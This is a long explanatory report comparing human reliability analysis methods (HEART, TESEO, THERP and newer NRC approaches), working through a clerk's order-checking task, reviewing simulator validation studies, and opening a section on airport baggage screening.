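Bell and Williams also checked the nominal HEPs in a chapter of the conference volume *Advances in Human Error, Reliability, Resilience, and Performance* (ed. Boring, 2017). Each independently matched the tasks in published experiments to HEART's types, and they then combined the error rates for each type. They agreed on most matches and discarded two experiments on which they could not agree. They took only one figure from each experiment so that no single study would dominate.

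| Type | Original nominal HEP | Newer average | Newer 5th to 95th percentile | Newer sources |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| D | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.19 | 54 |
| E | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.005 to 0.09 | 46 |
| F | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.00002 to 0.04 | 6 |
| G | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 0.0002 to 0.01 | 8 |
| H | 0.00002 | 0.00004 | none | 2 |

The averages are geometric means, which are averages taken on a logarithmic scale. Across all the types except the miscellaneous one, their correlation with the original nominal values is 0.98. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the values run from 0.00002 to 0.55, and over such a wide range the correlation can be very high even if one value is wrong by a factor of five, as it was for type G.

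The new data support the central estimate for Type E but widen its range. The original value came from eight sources, and the new one comes from 46 studies with about 510,000 trials in total. If the clerk's three conditions stay the same, the HEP is still about 0.10, but the bounds are now roughly 0.025 to 0.45.

The rise in type G brings the type G answer to about 0.01, which narrows the gap between the two descriptions of the clerk from fifty-fold to tenfold. But NARA has a task type with almost the same wording as type G, which its developers describe as a special case. Its nominal HEP is 0.0001, a quarter of Williams's original figure and a twentieth of the revised one, so the two attempts to improve on the original figure moved it in opposite directions.

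Bell and Williams say that data are scarce for both very rare errors and very unfamiliar tasks. Rare errors are hard to measure partly because they require so many trials. At a true rate of 0.0004, 10,000 trials would produce about four errors. Data on very unfamiliar tasks are even harder to collect, because each participant can be unfamiliar with a task only once.

### Radiation screening at ports

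*Quantifying Human Behavior and Decision Errors in Security Screening Operations* (Brigantic, Perkins and colleagues, 2020), from the US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest laboratory, applies HEART directly to screening for radiological and nuclear material at American ports of entry. It models how staff might depart by mistake from a prescribed procedure. The team translates influences such as workload, training and the physical environment into error-producing conditions, judges the proportion of each, and calculates a probability of human error for every stage of the process.

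By working stage by stage, a port can see where better training or a lighter workload would help most. But the worked example demonstrates the calculation with assumed inputs and a notional port, so its output can't be taken as the error rate of real officers.

A port that combined the stages into one miss rate would also have to account for dependence between them, and HEART has no formulas for this. Chandler and colleagues suggest that NARA analysts could borrow the dependence model from another method, such as THERP, and the same would work here.

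### When conditions overlap

To calculate a single HEP, HEART analysts multiply together the factors for each condition, which assumes that a condition raises error by the same factor whether or not the others are present. *Neural network based human reliability analysis method in production systems* (2022) identifies ignoring these dependencies as a source of error in HEART's results, and proposes a neural network that considers the factors together. Bell and Holroyd also list the missing dependencies as a weakness.

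In *Estimating the impact of label design on reducing the risk* (Aceves-Gonzalez, Caro-Rojas and colleagues, 2024), eight experienced nurses assessed the task of giving an intravenous drug in a simulated neonatal intensive care unit. They chose type G, with the revised HEP of 0.002, and rated a shortage of time (a bracket of 10), a lack of independent checking (2.7), distraction (3.7) and drug labels that look too much alike (6.6). The product of the four brackets is about 664, which raises the HEP to 1.33.

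A probability cannot be 1.33, so the researchers capped it at 1. Taken literally, a probability of 1 means that a nurse in the scenario always makes an error, which is hard to believe of any hospital procedure in regular use. The estimate is too high partly because the researchers chose both the first and the second condition with heavy workload in mind. The nurses were short of time because they had too many patients and tasks, and nobody could check their work for much the same reason. If these are largely one problem, the calculation counts it twice.

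A condition can also overlap with a task type. Type D already describes a task done quickly or with little attention, so an analyst who chooses it and then adds a shortage of time may be counting the hurry twice. Bell and Holroyd also warn about this. Double counting can only raise the estimate, but overlap does not always make it too high, because exhaustion and time pressure could be worse together than their separate multipliers suggest.

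There is a partial remedy for impossible probabilities. SPAR-H, the simplified method based on THERP, includes a correction that keeps the result below 1:

HEP = nominal × M ÷ [nominal × (M − 1) + 1]

Here M is the product of all the multipliers. For the nurses' figures, the correction gives 0.57 instead of 1.33. The clerk's HEP falls only slightly, from 0.10 to 0.09. The correction keeps the HEP from exceeding 1, but it doesn't prevent the same problem from being counted twice.

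Williams conceded in 1988 that his conditions and data were not definitive, but maintained that they came from experimental and epidemiological studies. He also reported that HEART's estimates tend to be slightly higher than the error rates seen in practice. For a safety engineer, overestimating error is usually better than underestimating it. But when someone is deciding whether software should replace a clerk, an overestimate makes the clerk look worse than the evidence warrants.

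In their review, Bell and Williams gathered evidence on how conditions combine but left the details to other papers. They conclude that HEART's basic structure is well supported. That may be true on average, but an analyst can't use an average to determine whether two particular conditions, such as the nurses' workload and their lack of checking, are really the same condition.

### Whose judgement?

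The proportions are the most obviously subjective part of HEART. The formula does not specify whether distraction in a noisy office should be rated 0.3 or 0.6, and for the clerk this choice would multiply the HEP by either 1.9 or 2.8.

In the drug study, the nurses' ratings were often fairly close. Their ratings for shortage of time ranged from 0.8 to 1, but the eight nurses could discuss their scores, so the ratings were not independent. They disagreed more about the task type. Some thought type C, a complex task that needs a high level of skill, fit better than type G, because the scenario left little time to correct errors and staff are not always highly motivated. The revised HEP for type C is 0.17, which is 85 times the value for type G.

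The nurses could also plausibly classify a confusing label under either of two conditions, a mismatch between the designer's and the user's understanding (×8) or an inconsistent display (×3). The first gave estimates of 1.33 for the old labels and 0.51 for a clearer design, and the second gave 0.57 and 0.32. Choosing the second condition more than halves the estimate for the old labels, but the clearer design has the lower estimate under both. This result still depends on the nurses' belief that clearer labels would help, since they supplied the ratings.

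Aghaei and colleagues try to improve the proportions by asking experts how sure they are. In their example, an analyst would normally give more weight to a consultant with a doctorate in electrical engineering than to a less experienced safety auditor, but might reconsider if the auditor were much more confident. The researchers combine such opinions using Z-numbers, which pair a vague estimate with a rating of its reliability. Others have tried fuzzy sets and formal ranking methods. These methods handle opinions more carefully, but a confident expert can still be wrong, and none of them replaces a count of actual errors.

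Chandler and colleagues rate HEART as poorly reproducible and highly sensitive to small changes in how a task is described. They attribute most of this to the choice of task type, which seems right given the clerk's fifty-fold range. Williams's answer was largely about the assessors. He wanted them to have a good education, some grasp of statistics and the ability to see a job from the worker's point of view, and he reported that those with longer training produced more precise estimates.

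## TESEO, and one task estimated by all three methods

TESEO is much quicker than THERP or HEART. The analyst picks five numbers from short tables and multiplies them, so an estimate takes a few minutes. G. C. Bello and V. Colombari introduced the method in *The Human Factors in Risk Analyses of Process Plants* (1980) as a model of control-room operators in chemical plants and similar industries.

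### Five factors

HEP = K1 × K2 × K3 × K4 × K5

K1 is a starting error probability for the type of task. The other four factors adjust it for the time available, the operator's training, the operator's state of mind and the surroundings.

| Factor | Situation | Value |
|---|---|---:|
| K1: type of task | Simple, routine | 0.001 |
| | Routine, but requires attention | 0.01 |
| | Not routine | 0.1 |
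| K2: time available, routine task | 2 seconds | 10 |
| | 10 seconds | 1 |
| | 20 seconds | 0.5 |
| K2: time available, non-routine task | 3 seconds | 10 |
| | 30 seconds | 1 |
| | 45 seconds | 0.3 |
| | 60 seconds | 0.1 |
| K3: operator | Carefully selected, expert, well trained | 0.5 |
| | Average knowledge and training | 1 |
| | Little knowledge, poorly trained | 3 |
| K4: state of mind | Normal situation | 1 |
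| | Potential emergency | 2 |
| | Grave emergency | 3 |
| K5: surroundings and equipment | Excellent conditions, excellent interface | 0.7 |
| | Good conditions, good interface | 1 |
| | Moderate conditions, moderate interface | 3 |
| | Moderate conditions, poor interface | 7 |
| | Worst conditions, poor interface | 10 |

Most of these values came from Britain's Systems Reliability Service. Unlike HEART's conditions, TESEO's factors can lower the HEP as well as raise it.

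Available time makes the most difference. A routine task is 20 times as likely to go wrong with two seconds available as with 20, and a non-routine task is 100 times as likely to go wrong with three seconds as with a minute. With a minute available and otherwise ordinary conditions, a non-routine task has an HEP of 0.01, only twice the 0.005 for a routine task that requires attention. That may be reasonable for a trained operator responding to a clear alarm, but a minute is little help to someone who has never seen the task before.

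### Moving a product between tanks

In a published example, an operator has to send the right product from one tank to another by opening remotely located valves. The operator has average experience and five minutes to do it, in a control room that is rather noisy and badly lit.

Routine task requiring attention: K1 = 0.01

Time available: K2 = 0.5

Average experience: K3 = 1

Normal situation: K4 = 1

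Noise, poor lighting and a poor interface: K5 = 10

HEP: 0.01 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 10 = 0.05

The operator therefore fails in one transfer out of 20. If the control room showed valve positions and were better lit and quieter, K5 would be 1 and the HEP would fall to 0.005.

Five minutes gets the same K2 as 20 seconds because the table has no entry for a longer time. The value of 10 for the surroundings also seems harsh. An analyst who thought the noise and lighting were only moderately bad would choose 7, which gives an HEP of 0.035.

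THERP's values for a similar error are lower. Leva (2005), in *Human Errors Analysis and Safety Management Systems in Hazardous Activities*, reprints the handbook's estimates for choosing the wrong valve. They run from 0.001 for a clearly labelled valve set apart from similar ones to 0.01 for a badly labelled valve in a group of valves that look alike. The worst conditions raise the HEP tenfold, as in TESEO, but both ends of THERP's range are a fifth of TESEO's. Part of the difference may be that THERP's figures are for picking one valve by hand, while TESEO's are for the whole transfer.

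### What TESEO is good for

*Reliability Analysis* (Mafu, 2017) describes TESEO as quick, straightforward and applicable to many control-room designs and procedures. It also considers the method suitable for sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes one factor at a time to see how much the result changes. In the tank example, improving the room cuts the HEP tenfold, whereas replacing the operator with a carefully selected expert only halves it.

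The ranking, however, depends on the values in the tables. The tenfold improvement is one K5 value divided by another, so the calculation can't show whether better displays and lighting help that much. Mafu considers the factor values unsubstantiated and finds too little theory or evidence to justify multiplying them. Five factors are also too few to describe everything that makes people err.

Multiplying the factors causes some of the same problems as in HEART. A grave emergency usually leaves little time, so an analyst who applies both K2 and K4 may be counting one problem twice. The product can also exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. This happens in 71 of the 450 combinations the tables allow, and the highest product is 90.

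### The clerk again

The clerk's check is routine but requires attention (0.01). The clerk has more than 20 seconds for each order (0.5), average training (1), no emergency (1) and a decent office with a legible form (1).

0.01 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0.005

On this estimate, the clerk misses one bad order in 200. The analyst would have to allow the clerk only two seconds per order, or assume both poor training and a badly designed form in a mediocre office, to raise the estimate to one in ten.

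TESEO does not account for boredom. Its K4 factor covers only anxiety and has its best value for a normal situation, so a clerk in the fourth hour of dull work gets that value. TESEO also has no factor for how rarely a bad order turns up. These omissions matter little for an operator handling a plant emergency, but a great deal for someone looking through hundreds of harmless orders.

The table lists this estimate alongside those from THERP and HEART, including estimates for the alternative descriptions of the clerk. The last column applies each estimate to a year with 200 bad orders.

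| Method | Description of the task | Adjustments | Estimated miss rate | Expected misses in 200 |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| THERP, checking | Checks another person's work with written materials | None | about 0.1 | 20 |
| THERP, step by step | Follows a long procedure and reads a plain entry | None | 0.011 | 2 |
| HEART, type E | Routine, highly practised, rapid task | × 4.9 for a weak signal, little independent checking and four repetitive hours | 0.10 | 20 |
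| HEART, type G | Familiar task done by a motivated expert to the highest standards | The same × 4.9 | 0.002, or 0.01 with the revised nominal HEP | 0.4 or 2 |
| TESEO | Routine task that requires attention | × 0.5 for ample time | 0.005 | 1 |

The clerk's work best fits the descriptions of checking in THERP and type E in HEART. With those descriptions, THERP and HEART each predict about 20 missed orders a year, and TESEO predicts one.

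### Why the answers differ

The match between THERP and HEART is partly luck. THERP's 0.1 comes straight from a table, while HEART's 0.10 is the product of a much lower nominal HEP and three judgements about conditions. Without the debatable condition for independent checking, HEART's estimate would be 0.05.

HEART and TESEO start from similar values, 0.02 and 0.01, so the starting values account for only a factor of two in the twentyfold gap between their answers. The rest comes from the adjustments. The HEART analyst multiplied 0.02 by 4.9 for the clerk's conditions, while the TESEO analyst halved 0.01 because there was plenty of time.

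Suppose the analyst ignores all the adjustments and asks only how often a person gets a routine step wrong when it needs a little care. THERP's two-step tree gives 0.011, HEART's type E gives 0.02 and TESEO's K1 gives 0.01. The methods therefore disagree much less about routine work than about checking. (This is weak evidence that the figures are right, since all three methods date from a period when error data were scarce and may have drawn on some of the same studies and opinions.)

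The estimates for checking differ because each method measures a different error. THERP's 0.1 is the chance that a checker fails to notice someone else's mistake, including times when the checker barely looks. TESEO's HEP is the chance that an operator fails to carry out an action. An operator who opens the wrong valve will often see a tank level or pressure move the wrong way, whereas a clerk who passes a bad order may never hear about it. HEART's estimate falls between the two because it covers the whole task and includes the condition for independent checking.

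The three methods also treat time differently. TESEO uses the number of seconds available before the operator must act, and for a routine task, time beyond 20 seconds has no effect. HEART has a large multiplier for a shortage of time and small ones for long spells of repetitive work and, in the revised version, the time of day. THERP's value for a checker does not depend on time, although an analyst can add a multiplier for stress if the checker has to hurry.

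Leva describes another model, by R. E. Giuntini, that borrows the "bathtub curve" engineers use for equipment. In this model, a worker's error rate falls while they learn the job, stays level for a time and then rises with fatigue or loss of motivation. TESEO accounts for learning through K3 but not for fatigue, while HEART accounts for both.

How the analyst describes the clerk can change the estimate more than the choice of method does. Within HEART alone, plausible descriptions gave probabilities from 0.002 to 0.45, a 225-fold range. Mafu reports that analysts using THERP have also reached very different results for the same task. Leva quotes the Italian engineer P. Vestrucci, who argued that an error probability for reading an instrument means little until the analyst also specifies the surroundings, the instrument and the training of the staff. By this standard, the clerk's 0.005 and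 0.1 are incomplete without the descriptions beside them.

For the clerk, THERP's checking value is probably the best starting point, because it is the only one of these figures specifically about checking. TESEO's is the least suitable. Planting as few as 50 known bad orders in the queue would help show which is closer to the clerk's true miss rate. A clerk with a true miss rate of 0.1 would catch all 50 in only about one in 200 such tests, compared with 78% of tests for a clerk with a true miss rate of 0.005.

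### Typical values for reading, checking and noticing

HEPs usually range from 0.001 to 0.1, and Kishani and Asadi put most safety-critical and business uses between 0.001 and 0.01. In their simulations of disk replacement, human error noticeably increased data loss mainly when the HEP was above 0.01. At an HEP of 0.1, it increased data loss about tenfold.

The next table groups values by what the person has to do. All but the last row come from THERP.

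| What the person does | Error | Nominal HEP |
|---|---|---:|
| Reads a display, meter or graph | Misreads the value | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| Copies a number of more than three digits | Gets a digit wrong | 0.001 per digit |
| Picks a valve to operate by hand | Picks the wrong one | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| Does simple arithmetic | Gets the wrong answer | 0.01 |
| Reads a printed record of many measurements | Misreads the value | 0.05 |
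| Sees the result of a calculation | Fails to notice that it is out of range | 0.05 |
| Reads an instrument that has jammed, with nothing to signal the fault | Fails to notice | 0.1 |
| Checks another person's work | Misses an error | about 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Does a fairly simple task rapidly or with scant attention (HEART type D) | Gets it wrong | 0.09 |

People are much worse at noticing that something is wrong than at doing something right. The chance of making a mistake in simple arithmetic is 0.01, but the chance of failing to notice an out-of-range answer is 0.05. The chance of misreading an analogue meter is about 0.003, but the chance of failing to notice that it has jammed is about 0.1. To notice a fault, a person looking at the right thing also needs some idea of what the value should be and a reason to doubt the one shown.

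Inspection is harder to reduce to one number because, in Swain and Guttmann's walk-round model, the HEP depends on how many times the inspector has already passed the fault.

The step-by-step estimate of 0.011 for the clerk treated the order like a digital display. If the order is a crowded form with dozens of entries, it is more like a printed record of many measurements. Using the printed-record value of 0.05 instead raises the estimate to about 0.06, which removes more than half of the gap between THERP's two estimates.

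All of these figures are rough. *Human Error Probabilities*, part of the textbook *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk*, describes a similar list of error rates as "broad guidelines" and explains that the examples are assessments from site safety studies, so they are estimates rather than counts.

A screening task is most like checking another person's work or noticing a jammed instrument, because the item is nearly always fine, someone else produced it, and nothing signals the exception. A miss rate of about 0.1 is therefore a more sensible first guess than the 0.001 to 0.01 for reading and operating equipment. The rate might be lower if the screener has to find one plainly visible feature and record it, such as the expiry date on a licence. It might be higher if the screener is rushed, or if the target is hard to recognise even when looked at directly, a case that THERP's checking values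 do not cover.

None of the values for checking or noticing includes false alarms, which a comparison with screening software also needs.

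## How well the estimates match observed performance

Testing an HEP requires a count of real errors, which nobody has for most of the tasks that THERP, HEART and TESEO cover. Researchers have partly got round this by asking analysts to estimate known error rates without seeing the answers, and by comparing analysts' predictions with the failures of trained crews in simulated accidents. They have tested HEART and THERP, or methods derived from THERP, in both ways. None of the exercises below included TESEO.

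### Thirty tasks with known error rates

Barry Kirwan and his colleagues published the best-known test of the first kind in 1997. Thirty assessors each estimated HEPs for the same 30 tasks, ten using THERP, ten using HEART and ten using JHEDI. JHEDI (Justified Human Error Data Information) is a quick proprietary method for nuclear plants. Kirwan had developed it himself, so the test was not fully independent.

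Aceves-Gonzalez and colleagues report in a summary that the estimates as a whole correlated significantly with the true values, as did those of 23 individual assessors. On average, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value. Scores on this measure, over 30 tasks, ranged from 60% to 87%, and the highest with HEART was about 77%. Bell and Holroyd report that all three methods were reasonably accurate and that none outperformed the others.

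A factor of ten is a generous margin for calling an estimate accurate. If the true error rate is 1%, any estimate from 0.1% to 10% qualifies. A clerk with a 1% error rate who sees 200 bad orders a year would miss about two of them, but predictions of one miss every five years and 20 misses a year would both count as accurate. More than a quarter of the estimates in Kirwan's test were off by more than a factor of ten.

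THERP's estimate of the clerk's miss rate is 0.1 and TESEO's is 0.005, a twentyfold difference. If the true rate were between 0.01 and 0.05, both estimates would still count as accurate, because each would be within a factor of ten of it.

The target is also easy to hit if the true rates don't vary much. If they all lay between 0.001 and 0.1, the usual range for HEPs, an assessor who wrote 0.01 for every task would score 100% without reading the descriptions. But those answers wouldn't correlate with the true values, so the correlations are the more impressive part of Kirwan's result. They show that most of the assessors could, to some extent, tell error-prone tasks from safe ones.

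### Crews in the Halden simulator

Kirwan's approach needs recorded error rates, which hardly exist for decisions made during nuclear accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its partners therefore compared HRA predictions with the performance of real control-room crews in a full-scale plant simulator at the Halden Reactor Project, a research centre in Norway. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (NRC, 2014) reports the results. Fourteen crews of licensed operators each faced four simulated accidents, and 13 teams of analysts supplied 14 sets of predictions. The analysts' methods included HEART, several methods related to THERP, SPAR-H and newer approaches such as ATHEANA. The crews did not know the accidents in advance, and the staff who scored the crews did not see the predictions.

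Two of the accidents began with a ruptured tube in a steam generator, where hot coolant from the reactor boils a separate supply of water called feedwater. The crew has to find the damaged generator and isolate it before too much coolant leaks out. The other two began with a total loss of feedwater. If the crew can't restore it, they have to "bleed and feed", which means pumping water into the reactor circuit and letting it escape through relief valves. Each type of accident had a standard version and a version with extra faults.

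| Task | What the crew faced | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---:|
| Find and isolate the ruptured steam generator | Standard version | 1 of 14 |
| | Broken steam line and no radiation readings | 7 of 14 |
| Start bleed and feed before the steam generators run dry | Standard version | 0 of 10 |
| | Two of three level gauges wrong, and a weak pump | 7 of 10 |
| Shut off a leaking relief valve within five minutes | Indicator shows the valve open | 0 of 7 |
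| | Indicator wrongly shows the valve closed | 7 of 7 |

The feedwater rows cover only ten crews because of simulator problems. Half the crews had one version of the valve indicator and half had the other.

A failure here usually means that the crew missed a deadline, not that the reactor was damaged. All 14 crews eventually isolated the ruptured generator. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016), a paper on this study and its American successor, explains that several deadlines were stricter than those in ordinary risk assessments. The failure rates in the table are therefore higher than the HEPs a plant would use for similar actions.

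Taken together, the predictions mostly followed the order of difficulty, but individual analyses did less well. The NRC found that many ranked the tasks' difficulty differently from what the crews experienced, and that some gave tasks of very different difficulty HEPs within a factor of ten of each other. Even without the highest and lowest prediction for each task, the rest typically differed by a factor of about 100 in the tube ruptures and about ten in the feedwater accidents.

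Many analysts also gave HEPs that were too low for the hardest tasks. In some cases they correctly identified what would trouble the crews but did not raise the HEP to match. No method was consistently too high or too low, which is a problem for anyone who uses a simple method as a cautious first pass. Swain had defended the simplifications in ASEP, his short version of THERP, by claiming that they would generally produce high HEPs, but ASEP's estimates seemed too low for two of the hardest tasks in the tube ruptures.

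The team using HEART ranked the tube-rupture tasks about as well as any other team, but did less well on the feedwater accidents. The team kept choosing the same task type, changing the state of a system by following a procedure, because most of HEART's other task types did not fit. The NRC rated HEART's numerical predictions as only "fair" overall.

In MERMOS, a method from the French utility EDF, analysts write stories of how a crew might fail and then estimate the probability of each element. The stories matched what happened in the simulator rather well, especially for the harder tasks. However, the human error probabilities varied less between easy and hard tasks than they should have, so understanding how crews will fail doesn't seem to be enough to predict how often they will.

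The feedwater accidents also tested THERP's model of dependence. Seven crews in the harder version failed to start bleed and feed before the steam generators ran dry. They had another 25 minutes to do it, and all seven succeeded, although many of the analysts had assumed that the first failure would make a second more likely. At THERP's "high" level of dependence, each crew would have had at least a 50% chance of failing again, so the chance of all seven succeeding would have been less than 1%.

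One explanation is negative dependence, since the crews had by then had more time and more cues than at the first deadline. None of the analysts allowed for this. The result is weaker evidence about two clerks who check the same order, because the second clerk usually has no more information than the first.

### Why fourteen crews are too few

Small human error probabilities (HEPs) are hard to test in a simulator because trained crews seldom fail, as Forester, Kolaczkowski and colleagues warned in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) in the Context of HRA Validation/Benchmarking*, a planning paper for the Halden work. Accidents so hard that 20 to 50% of crews fail usually require unlikely combinations of faults. They are also less interesting, because most methods would give them a high HEP anyway.

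If the true HEP is 0.01, there is an 87% chance that all 14 crews will succeed. If it is 0.001, the chance is 99%. Fourteen successes therefore can't show which value is right, although the two differ tenfold.

The NRC dealt with this by calculating a range for each observed error rate, using Bayesian updating. The calculation starts with a distribution that expresses very little prior knowledge and adjusts it to fit the failures. For the feedwater accidents, the mean of the adjusted distribution is:

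(number of failures + 0.5) ÷ (number of crews + 1)

Seven failures in ten give a mean of 0.68, and the upper end of the 90% range is only about twice the lower end. Zero failures in ten give a mean of about 0.05 and a range from 0.0002 to 0.17, which is wide enough to include almost any sensible prediction. The study is therefore most informative about very high HEPs and least informative about values of 0.001 to 0.01, which are common in THERP's tables.

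Because of this, the NRC gave more weight to the order of difficulty than to the failure counts. Its assessors worked out that order partly from near misses and the problems they saw crews having. This uses more of the evidence, but it also makes the standard for checking the estimates partly a matter of judgement.

### Two teams with the same method

Two teams used the same method in only one case at Halden, so it was hard to tell whether a bad prediction came from the method or from the people applying it. A second study, at an American plant's training simulator, addressed this problem. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes nine teams of analysts. Two used ATHEANA, two used SPAR-H, two used ASEP, and three used closely related combinations of decision trees, time curves and THERP. Unlike most of the Halden analysts, they could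 visit the plant, watch a crew in training and interview the trainers.

Four crews of five operators worked through three accidents. All four crews failed the hardest task, which was to stop the main coolant pumps and start a backup pump after the seals had lost their cooling. A separate electrical fault was setting off alarms at the same time. Three of the four also failed to isolate a ruptured steam generator in time when the rupture followed a loss of feedwater. All four started bleed and feed, even though an instrument showed water flowing to the steam generators when none was arriving. None of the three crews tested on an uncomplicated tube rupture failed.

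Most teams of analysts ranked the four tasks correctly, though some swapped the two hardest. All nine recognised the plain tube rupture as the easiest, but their estimates for it differed the most, by a factor of about 1,000, compared with 10 to 30 for the other tasks. Liao and colleagues suggest that HRA analysts have no agreed baseline HEP for good conditions. The wide spread casts doubt on estimates for routine office work, which has more in common with the easy task than with an emergency.

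Teams using the same method usually produced estimates within about a factor of ten of each other. SPAR-H seemed less consistent than the other methods, but only two or three teams used each method, so this could be chance. One of the larger gaps arose because a team had misunderstood the definition of the failure.

Some of the agreement was also weaker than it looked. In *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*, the full account of the American study, Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016) compared the reasoning behind the HEPs and found several cases in which teams had reached similar values for different reasons. One team might expect the crew to misunderstand the situation, while another might expect them to understand it but carry out the response badly. A plant would need clearer displays or different training in the first case, and perhaps simpler controls in the second.

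In the American study, analysts with the same method and the same documents disagreed for several reasons. Some allowed for the crew catching its own mistakes and others did not, sometimes because they preferred a cautious answer. They divided tasks into steps differently and disagreed about how long each step would take. They also formed different impressions from interviews with the trainers. Where a method had no factor for something that obviously mattered, some analysts stretched another factor to cover it.

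Boring, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregation of Autocalculated Human Error Probabilities from Tasks to Human Failure Events*, describe a European comparison in the 1980s in which teams needed three rounds to reach a similar enough level of detail in their task analyses to compare results. They think the Halden organisers defined each failure more precisely than working analysts are used to. Analysts may therefore disagree more in everyday work than these studies suggest.

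### From judgement to measured data

The NRC has since tried to improve HRA by collecting error rates. In their 2021 draft, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra concede that many older methods lacked a strong basis in data, and that the resulting uncertainty is sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions.

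The data come from plant operations, simulators, other industries and published experiments, along with some expert judgement, and are sorted into 27 tables. Twenty of these cover one performance-shaping factor each. Three factors (how familiar the situation is, how good the information is and how complex the task is) have tables of base human error probabilities (HEPs). The other 17, which include noise, poor visibility, interruptions and mental fatigue, have tables of weights for adjusting an HEP. The remaining tables cover topics such as the lowest error rates people achieve, how factors combine, dependence and recovery.

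IDHEAS-DATA is a broader project than Bell and Williams's review of HEART. It also sorts errors by which mental function failed (detection, understanding, decision-making, action or coordination between teams), so a study of people misreading dials can inform estimates for other detection tasks, even in a different industry.

Detection matters most for the clerk. In IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC method based on these data, the lowest HEP is 0.0001 for a failure of detection and 0.001 for a failure of understanding. THERP's value for a checker is 0.1, a thousand times higher than the lowest HEP for detection. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the IDHEAS-ECA figure applies only when nothing makes the task harder. If both are roughly right, people can detect a clear signal almost every time, and job conditions cause nearly all of a checker's misses.

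Using experimental data still requires judgement. Analysts have to decide which function failed in an experiment, and whether a volunteer's task of searching for shapes on a screen resembles a control-room operator's job. Many studies also involve several factors at once, so Xing and colleagues have to separate the factors' effects before using the results.

Software can also estimate HEPs in place of an analyst. Boring and colleagues simulated a nuclear plant losing all its power and had a program calculate a new HEP at each of more than 50 steps in the emergency procedures. The average was about 0.0028 after the plant lost its grid connection and 0.0041 after the diesel generators also failed. Unlike a group of analysts, such a program always produces the same estimate from the same inputs, but that estimate can still be wrong. Its developers suggest validating it against observed performance,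 since human analysts vary too much to be a good benchmark.

### Is "human error" the right thing to count?

Some safety researchers think that better data would not solve the problem. Sidney Dekker, in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* (2006), argues that an error is a symptom of trouble elsewhere in the system, such as a confusing display or a conflict between safety and speed, so the error itself still needs explaining. Erik Hollnagel, who developed the CREAM method, came to a similar view. He argues that people constantly adjust their work to the conditions they find, that these adjustments are also why things normally go well, and that observers call one an "error" only after it has turned out badly. If so, an HEP does not really describe a person or even a task.

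The Halden results give these critics good material. In the leaking-valve task, all the crews came from the same plant, used the same procedures and had the same five minutes. Every crew succeeded when the indicator showed that the valve was open, and every crew failed when it showed that the valve was closed. The failure rate went from 0 to 100% because of one indicator. (A relief valve stuck open behind a misleading indicator was also part of the accident at Three Mile Island.)

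In the bleed-and-feed task, the procedure told crews to start when the water level fell below 12% in two of the three steam generators. Two gauges were stuck just above 12%, so the readings would never meet that condition, however empty the generators were. A crew could therefore fail by following the procedure exactly. Recording this as a human error seems perverse, and an engineer who saw only the count of seven failures in ten would have no reason to check the gauges.

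Performance also depends on how a crew works together. The NRC saw large differences between crews in leadership, communication and the route they took through the procedures, and an early choice could change what the plant did next. Most HRA methods assume one typical crew and don't account for these differences or their effects.

HRA practitioners have a fair answer to part of this criticism. An HEP is supposed to depend on the system, which is why the methods have performance-shaping factors, and a competent analyst should assign a higher HEP when an indicator is broken. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* shows that most of the Halden analysts did this. Their HEPs for the misleading valve indicator and the missing radiation readings were well above those for the other tube-rupture tasks, although the increases were often too small.

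### What a rough number is good for

Practitioners also reply that an HEP can be useful for comparisons without being accurate, as Swain and Guttmann argued for THERP. Leaving human error out of a risk calculation would in effect set its probability to zero. The NRC notes that many risk assessments need only the relative sizes of the HEPs. Boring and colleagues argue similarly that putting numbers on possible errors during design helps engineers decide which to tackle first, and that an estimate for a single step gives them something specific to fix.

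Ranking risks by their estimates is convincing when the differences are large. If one risk appears to be a thousand times greater than another, an error of a factor of ten in either estimate won't change the order, but if it appears to be only twice as great, the order could easily be wrong.

Analysts at Halden also did not always err in the same direction, so their errors would not cancel out in a comparison. For the bleed-and-feed task with faulty gauges, many analyst teams set the HEP too low for the first deadline, which seven of ten crews missed, and too high for the second, which nobody missed. The predictions as a group made the second deadline look harder than the first, so plant staff who relied on them would have worried more about the deadline that every crew met.

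An office could reasonably use HEART to decide whether to redesign its order form or hire a second clerk first, as long as the estimated benefits were far enough apart. Choosing between the clerk and a program that misses 5% of bad orders requires a much more accurate estimate. If the clerk's estimated miss rate is 10% and the estimate is good to within a factor of ten, the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 100%, so the program might miss five times as many bad orders as the clerk or a twentieth as many.

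## Airport baggage screening: fatigue, repetition and rare targets

Airport security is one of the few jobs in which employers routinely count misses. An officer at an X-ray machine decides within seconds, from an image, whether to let a passenger's bag through or send it for a manual search. Kudrick, Caggiano and Speed (2015), in *Human Factors within the Transportation Security Administration*, describe this as repetitive work in which officers search cluttered images for subtle items that hardly ever appear. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) then had about 55,000 officers, who screened almost 650 million passengers a year.

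The task is harder than the clerk's because an officer has to find an object in a crowded picture and then recognise it, so misses include both slips and misjudgements. Officers also work fast. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, recorded an average of 3.6 to 3.8 seconds per image at one international airport, where an ordinary session lasted about 20 minutes and covered roughly 120 images.

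American officers usually spend 30 minutes at a time at the X-ray machine, and European rules allow 20. Neither limit seems to come from research on baggage screening. People in the industry tend to justify both with older experiments on radar operators.

### Two hours without a break

The TSA wanted to know whether 30 minutes was the right time limit for X-ray analysis, so Sandia, the laboratory where Swain had developed THERP, designed a study. *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* (Speed, Silva and colleagues, 2015) describes software that imitated the checkpoint's X-ray console, including its control panel. The researchers set it up with eye-tracking cameras at six airports. The work lasted six months and involved 187 officers, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Data collection for the Transportation Security Administration*.

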